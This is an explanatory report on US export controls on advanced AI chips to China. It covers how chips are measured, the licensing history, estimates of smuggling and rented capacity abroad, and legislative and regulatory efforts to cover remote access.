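# Banning Chinese companies' physical and remote access to controlled AI chips

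## AI chip export controls before rented computing was covered

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence chips to China. The restrictions began in October 2022 and governed who could obtain a chip and where it could go, but they mostly did not cover renting. A Chinese company could usually pay a data centre in another country to run its software on chips it could not buy, and receive the results over a network. Export lawyers call this remote access, and a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts it too. Banning both buying and remote access raises questions such as what counts as access and what makes a company Chinese. Most of the terms used to answer them come from the older rules on buying chips.

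The number of chips matters because training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and developers spread this work over many chips at once. A training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations would take about 7,900 years on one H200, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, but 29 days on 100,000 of them. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak speed. Running the finished model also takes chips, since every answer to a user requires more computation for as long as the service operates. A company with a few dozen advanced chips can do useful research, but it can't keep up with a rival that has a few hundred thousand.

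### When a chip needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. Under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sending a chip out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a licence for any of these. It can also control many chips made abroad, because its "foreign direct product" rules cover certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. The H200, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, falls under the EAR for this reason.

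Whether a shipment needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS's Commerce Control List gives goods code numbers: 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip that needs a licence to go to China can go to Germany without one. Some users may trigger a licence requirement whatever the destination. A part that is harmless in an office computer can also need a licence if the seller knows it will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Many of the controls on users and uses apply only when the seller has such "knowledge".

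An exporter that needs a licence may still be granted one. BIS sets a review policy for each kind of application, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. By changing the review policy, BIS can open or close a market without changing the licence requirement.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China includes Hong Kong for export purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the chip rules treat Macau like the D:5 countries. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and Group D:4 contains those that raise concerns about missile technology.

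The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that exporters need a licence to supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which often refuses these licences, first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction (BIS, 2024). It can now also list a party if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party is acting against US national security or foreign policy. The telecommunications company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Most Chinese companies are not on it, but the AI chip controls cover them too.

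### How BIS measures a chip

The main yardstick for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to entry 3A090 define it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

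Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists a peak of 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips certain zeros and so doubles its nominal speed. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the H200 runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

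Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a, and BIS also controls some weaker chips that have high performance for their size. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. A data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so a thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

### From the first controls to the H200 decision

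The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China or Macau. BIS (2023) later explained that it imposed the controls because AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It defended acting quickly by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

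The 2022 controls soon showed two weaknesses. They covered only AI chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, versions with slower links, in China without a licence. The licence requirement also applied only to chips sent to China or Macau, so a Chinese company could have the unmodified chips delivered to a data centre it owned elsewhere.

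BIS dealt with both in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the link-speed test. It also extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some that also belong to more trusted groups, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. For most destinations outside D:5, it would presume approval. A change for the rest of the world mattered more to Chinese companies. A seller anywhere now needed a licence if it knew that the chips were going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) in Macau or a D:5 country, and BIS would presume denial. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur therefore faced much the same restrictions as its head office in Beijing.

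The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there. Its example of a target was a cloud provider with headquarters in China and servers abroad, in other words a Chinese company that owned the machines.

Nvidia's next redesign, the H20, ran at 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. This gave it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which controls began for a chip of its size. Even so, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

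In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and added controls on the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts still applied.

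Policy on direct sales to China then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write its working memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. The H200 is well within both limits. The MI325X, a rival chip from the US company AMD, only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 is far outside the limits.

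Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 from Taiwan must first enter the country, where it incurs a 25 per cent tariff. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from the batch. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The application must also describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and list any remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China or seven other places. BIS was therefore already addressing remote access in January 2026, but as a condition on chips it licensed for China.

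BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China and for chips that reach China from a third country. As a result, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### What became of the licensed sales

BIS approved large sales of AI chips to China, but deliveries were slow. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list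 of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. That percentage is correct for approvals (272,000 of 879,000), but approved chips have not necessarily been shipped.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it let in a limited number of H200s under case-by-case import licences, but most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland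 China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and the stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland at around 600,000. Dividing the sales by the stock gives about $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either Nvidia booked the revenue from most of that stock in another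 period or one of the figures is wrong.

The January 2026 policy remains in place, and the Commerce Department cited it in November as the basis for its H200 decisions. Chips up to roughly the H200's class can therefore legally be sold directly to China under licence. Nvidia has given up these sales for now, and Beijing had already been holding most of them back.

### The same server, rented

All of these rules concern a chip that changes hands or crosses a border. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a Chinese internet company wanted a server full of B200s for its subsidiary in Malaysia. Malaysia was not in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, so the destination alone did not trigger a licence requirement. But because the buyer's ultimate parent was in China, a seller who knew this would need a licence, and BIS would presume denial.

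Now suppose a Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent ordered an identical server. Its supplier would not have needed a licence. The firm could install the server in a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur and rent it to the same Chinese company, whose engineers could log in from Beijing and train a model on it. The server would stay in Malaysia under the Malaysian firm's ownership, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export. Other controls could still apply, for instance if the supplier knew the work was for a weapons programme, but they generally did not cover ordinary commercial AI. The 2023 rule had been written for Chinese companies that owned servers abroad, so it did not reach a company that only rented one.

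## How Chinese companies obtain controlled computing power

A company has physical access to a chip when it, or someone acting for it, possesses the chip and could move it, resell it or take it apart. It has remote access when it uses the chip over a network while someone else possesses it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that BIS enforcement staff had begun to map the two separately, with one list of countries where black-market dealers move restricted Nvidia chips on to China and another of countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. Remote use was still legal in August 2026.

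Physical and remote access each take several forms, which differ in who has the chip, who decides what it computes and who can stop the work.

| Form of access | Who possesses the chip | Who controls the work | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | The Chinese company, in China | The Chinese company | The company itself or the Chinese government |
| Smuggling | The Chinese buyer, in China | The Chinese buyer | The buyer itself or the Chinese government |
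| Offshore subsidiary | The subsidiary, abroad | The Chinese parent | The parent or the host country's government |
| Own servers in another firm's building | The customer, though the building's operator houses them | The customer | The operator, by cutting power or barring entry |
| Rental of whole machines | The provider | The customer | The provider |
| Shared cloud capacity | The provider | The customer, within limits the provider sets | The provider |
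| Managed training | The provider | The provider, on the customer's data and instructions | The provider |
| Paid queries to a model | The provider | The provider; the customer only writes the queries | The provider |

Once a chip is in China, nobody outside the country can easily prevent its use. Nvidia can refuse repairs and software updates, but the chip will keep working even if the buyer had no licence. A smuggler typically sets up a front company in a country where the chips need no licence, orders servers for a supposed data centre there, and hands them to brokers who ship them to China. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that traces illicit trade, also found restricted chips reaching China through purchases by universities. China does not forbid the resale of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers can look for customers fairly openly.

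Selling controlled chips to a Chinese company's offshore subsidiary has required a licence in almost every country since November 2023. The United States is an exception because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A Chinese company may therefore build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

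A company can own its servers and rent space for them in a data centre, an arrangement called colocation. The data-centre operator also supplies electricity and cooling. Because the tenant owns the chips, colocation is physical access, and a Chinese tenant needs the same licence as any other Chinese owner.

A customer that rents whole machines gets full control of the servers and can install what it likes, and the provider may have little idea what it is running. But the provider keeps the hardware and can disconnect the customer at any time. With shared cloud capacity, the provider also runs the software that divides its machines among customers, so it can see how much each customer uses and can close an account quickly.

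In managed training, the customer supplies its data and some instructions, the provider runs the job, and the customer usually receives the finished model. A customer that pays for queries gets only answers from a model someone else has trained. It can still save computing power by training its own model on those answers, a technique known as distillation.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that remote access has an advantage for the United States because the provider keeps control of the servers, so the US could cut Chinese companies off "almost instantly". This is most plausible when the provider is American. If a Malaysian firm owns the servers, the US government has to put pressure on the firm or on Malaysia, or block further supplies of chips.

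### INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance

The best-documented rentals involve Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200.

The smallest of them came to light in November 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat bought them only after it had INF Tech as a customer, according to PC Gamer's summary of the *Journal*'s report.

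Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Lawyers still considered the arrangement entirely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company, which sold them to an Indonesian company, and the chips stayed in Indonesia.

Tencent's rental is several times larger. The company, which owns the messaging service WeChat, uses Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia that belong to Datasection, a Tokyo firm. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent, acting through a third party, according to the passage quoted by Wccftech. Datasection's chief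 executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny this to *Barron's*, Asianet Newsable reported.

The 15,000 chips come from two Datasection purchases. The company agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka and ordered another 10,000 chips, the newer B300s, for a cluster in Sydney, according to Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. The Osaka chips cost $272 million, and a three-year contract worth $406 million supported the purchase, according to an article on the Tencent deal that MEXC republished. That is about $54,000 a chip to buy and $81,000 to rent for three years, or roughly $3 an hour. The rent from this one customer is about one and a half times the price of the hardware, though Datasection must also pay for power, buildings and finance.

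Tencent has the use of most of the 15,000 chips for three years, with options to extend. After three years the chips will be well into their useful life, so the arrangement is commercially close to ownership. Legally it was quite different from ownership, and the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) records that the deal broke no rule then in force. Nvidia said that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design".

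In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was planning an even larger deployment with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company. They would install about 500 Blackwell systems, containing roughly 36,000 B200s, in Malaysia. Aivres, the supplier in the INF Tech case, would provide the hardware, which could cost more than $2.5 billion. On the assumptions used earlier for the H200, a cluster of this size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

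Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani was to own and operate the machines, and that Nvidia regarded ByteDance's use of them as lawful if the cluster complied with US export controls. An Aolani spokesman said the company was then operating with only about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard. The plan would have multiplied that by 25 to serve one customer. The published accounts describe what the companies intended in March, so the figure of 36,000 chips may not match the number ByteDance has actually used. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, The Decoder reported.

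Revenue figures from DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore, also suggest that ByteDance rents heavily in the region. DayOne earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes to be ByteDance, according to the Korean article *US to Block China's Use of AI Chips Overseas* (Hwang, 2026). The figures don't show who owns the servers in DayOne's buildings, because a tenant may bring its own or have a cloud company install them.

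All three rentals were legal because the chips' owners, Indosat, Datasection and Aolani, were not Chinese companies on the reported facts. Under the rules at the time, legality generally depended only on the owner and its ultimate parent (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). It did not matter who had prompted the purchase, who would use the chips, or for how long.

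### Training data in suitcases

A company that rents chips abroad can carry its data there instead of sending it over a network. In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* without naming the company.

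The engineers carried the 80 terabytes of data because they thought sending it over the internet could take months. At a steady 100 megabits a second, it would take about 74 days. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program in China, since large changes would be difficult once they had left. To avoid attention at Malaysian customs, they split the drives among four suitcases instead of packing them all in one, as they had the year before. They came home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the parameters of the trained model.

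The company had also changed the legal entity it worked through. In July 2024 it had used the same data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, and late that year the data centre asked the Chinese company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The Chinese company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The two companies thought this might bring less scrutiny.

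Several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user of a chip, so Huang and Lin conclude that it is hard to tell whether anyone broke US rules. In May 2025, after the trip, the Commerce Department warned American companies to take steps to stop customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models, but it did not impose an outright ban on renting out chips for that purpose. A week after the story appeared, Malaysia's government was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

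The case fits the usual definition of remote access poorly, because the engineers were in the data centre and their data never crossed the internet, although someone else possessed the chips throughout. A ban on any use of a chip in someone else's possession would cover what the engineers did, but a ban only on use over a network might not.

Huang and Lin also found more ordinary arrangements. A Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. An investment fund lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease to them from Malaysia. One investor recalled that the fund's managers wanted to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

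Chinese companies can also rent banned chips inside China. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. A White House official had separately accused the company of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through a party in Thailand, Stanciuc reported. If the filings are right, Moonshot only rents the servers in China, but their chips arrived there in breach of US controls and should be counted as smuggled.

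### Estimates of smuggled chips

Most estimates of smuggling convert different chip models into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with the same computing speed as the H200 but less memory. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early and influential estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Using journalists' reports on the Chinese black market, they multiplied the probable number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell, and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. The range is wide because both numbers are uncertain and multiplying them compounds the errors. For comparison, Quartz reported that Chinese companies were planning to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western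 deserts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published an estimate in April 2026 that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods to reach this figure.

The first estimate starts from reported cases of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch compiled these cases from indictments and press reports, and they total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

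Working from the other direction, Epoch estimated about 700,000 by updating the CNAS method to allow for companies that smuggle chips for themselves without a dealer. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because they rely on some of the same reporting.

Two alleged cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro are accused of diverting chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, and Epoch lists the equivalent of another 111,000 as missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If Nvidia is right, Epoch's estimate should come down somewhat, though its model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had been smuggled.

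Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had estimated that the computing power smuggled through 2025 totaled 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Zakaria's and Epoch's estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 are fairly close, at 216,000 and 280,000. Epoch's total of 660,000 H100-equivalents is higher mostly because it assumed that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, each of which adds more than twice as much computing power as an H100.

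The highest figure comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues wrote on 12 November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure is based on the firm's proprietary model of where every AI chip is made and where it goes. It excludes chips designed to comply with export rules, such as the H20. Patel and colleagues gave no error range and did not say which years the figure covers.

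Converting 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips requires a guess about the mix of models. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million", or one kilowatt per chip. But the rest of the server uses power too. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and its B200 server up to 14.3, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s. That is equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.9 million H100s, two or three times Epoch's central estimate.

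Part of the difference is that Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents that year. At the same pace, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by the time SemiAnalysis published its figure. That is close to the low end of the SemiAnalysis range, but smuggling would have had to speed up a good deal in 2026 to reach the high end.

Nanos and colleagues described some of the public evidence in December. China's customs office records a server's country of origin, while Taiwan's records where it sends the goods. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China, which suggests that many servers arrive through other countries. Those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate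 the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

The price is the more persuasive evidence, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and licensed H200s, which travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, would also widen the gap between the two countries' records. At $54,000 a chip, the price Datasection paid, $11 billion would buy about 200,000 B200s, which would draw less than 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or from data that SemiAnalysis has not published.

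A narrower comparison from Epoch AI also suggests smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap covers only one route, so it can't replace an overall estimate.

### Estimates of rented capacity

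None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rented capacity is harder to measure because it leaves no mismatch in the trade records. A server declared as bound for Malaysia, for example, arrives there and stays. To find out who uses it, a researcher needs the provider's contracts or someone willing to talk about them.

The size of Southeast Asia's data-centre market sets a loose upper limit on the computing power Chinese companies can obtain there. Huang and Lin cite an estimate by the property company Jones Lang LaSalle that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025. The limit is loose because this figure covers every kind of server and customer. SemiAnalysis counted about 3,000 more megawatts under construction in Malaysia alone. Chinese firms dominate the region's market for rented AI computing,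 according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

The INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance deals total about 53,000 Blackwell chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents, if ByteDance's plan went ahead in full. Chinese companies probably rent several times that much computing power overall. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had imported legally or made itself, besides the 660,000 smuggled. For both estimates to be right, Chinese companies would have to be renting another 400,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. This inference is rough because the two estimates are for dates almost a year apart and each is uncertain.

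*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, similarly projects that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies can use, counting what they rent. If Washington stopped smuggling and remote access and ended the H200 licences, the United States would have twelve times as much. Assuming that the American total is the same in both cases, those three sources would supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies in the first case.

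## Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

BIS has advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. The argument has four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, allows the government to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items.
2. An item is a commodity, a piece of software or technology, which here means technical information.
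3. A customer who rents a chip over a network receives the results of a computation, while the chip stays where it is.
4. The customer has therefore received no controlled item, and the rental is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

The law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes the statute in much the same way. BIS reached this conclusion well before Congress passed the Act, in a January 2009 advisory opinion (the agency's reply to a question about how its rules apply). BIS found that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

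BIS treated hosted software similarly. Wiley explains that a company can run a program on an American server and let people abroad use it without exporting it, as long as the users can't download the program and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The value of the use doesn't matter, and by the same logic, the length and price of Tencent's lease from Datasection made no difference.

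The third step is the easiest to challenge, because some remote customers do receive an item. Freshfields warns that remote access to controlled technology can be an export, for example when a customer can open restricted design files stored on the server. But a company that uploads its own data, trains its own model and downloads the result normally has not received anything on the control list.

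BIS can withdraw an advisory opinion at any time, but it can't rewrite the statute. If the Act already covers rentals, BIS could have simply reversed its opinion. The think tank IAPS writes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that new legislation would "clarify" BIS's authority over cloud services, while the law firm Baker McKenzie writes that it would expand that authority. Baker McKenzie's description fits the words of the Act better, because a server in Osaka does not move when a customer in Shenzhen logs in, which makes it hard to call the login a shipment.

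### Weapons, military intelligence and the guidance of May 2025

Some rentals were still unlawful under the older position. "Catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR can require a licence for almost any item if the supplier knows that it is for a weapons programme or a military-intelligence service in certain countries. A related rule covers people and companies from the United States who support such work, and it can apply to services. An American engineer who knowingly helped a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model on rented chips could therefore need a licence, even though no chip had moved. Freshfields adds that some support may also need a licence from the Treasury's sanctions office.

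According to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in May 2025 that these controls could require a licence for giving access to advanced chips to train AI models, since such access could enable military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction in China, Macau and the other D:5 countries. The guidance did not treat all training for Chinese companies as military, and a supplier needed a licence only if it knew of a prohibited use. A model that writes software or answers questions can serve a bank as well as an intelligence agency, so a provider that asked little about its customer's plans would seldom learn enough to need a licence.

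The guidance seems to have had little effect on the large commercial rentals. Datasection agreed to buy its Osaka chips only two months later.

### Regulating the access itself

Congress could remove the difficulty by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the things that BIS may control. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored it, and two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a companion bill, S. 3519, according to Scott Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring.

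Under the House bill's definition, which Baker McKenzie quotes, remote access occurs when a foreign person uses an item subject to the EAR through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from a different location than the item. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie takes this condition to mean that the bill may not cover some cloud services. Freshfields describes a further requirement of at least negligence about remote access taking place, which could cover a provider that should have known but never checked.

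The bill would not by itself ban any rentals. It names no country or chip, and BIS would have to write rules specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence.

On a plain reading, the definition also excludes the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia, because it covers only access from "a location other than where the item is physically located" and they were in the same place as the chips. Logging in from a nearby hotel would have counted as remote access.

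The Senate bill is narrower in other ways. According to IAPS, it covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only access by a "foreign person of concern". That term covers the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and anyone subject to their jurisdiction. The access must also be through "infrastructure as a service", a term the bill takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

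"Infrastructure as a service" covers basic computing capacity on which the customer installs its own software. Under NIST's definitions, managed training would fall under "platform as a service", and a finished application such as a chatbot under "software as a service".

IAPS objects that the Senate wording would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not one that does so on a managed platform. Providers and customers could then avoid the law by switching to managed platforms. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies may rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60 per cent to the computing power they otherwise have, so even a partial switch could matter. It recommends adding platform services to the wording and naming machine-learning services explicitly.

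That seems right for a law about computing power, since the chips do the same work under either contract. The case for also covering software services is weaker. The House text appears to include them, which could give BIS power over who may use an American AI model, even where the customer never controls a chip.

BIS's existing power over models is unclear, as a recent case shows. The Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the military-intelligence controls and referred to "sending or taking" a model out of the United States. Anthropic shut off access to the models in response, so IAPS infers that the company took the letter to cover remote use. But a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model, and BIS's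 older advice on hosted software would not have treated such use as an export.

An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the new one was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July 2026. In a coalition letter published in June by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), supporters asked Congress to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. A month later, three other chip bills seemed likely to be included in the Senate's version of that act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). They dealt with congressional review of chip exports, security measures for chips and sales of chipmaking equipment.

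The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticised the H200 approvals, said it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If he is right, the bill would go further than the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow BIS to act but not oblige it to. The defence bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week.

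### Regulating the hardware instead

BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The rule applies to the delivery of chips and leaves the definition of an export unchanged. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

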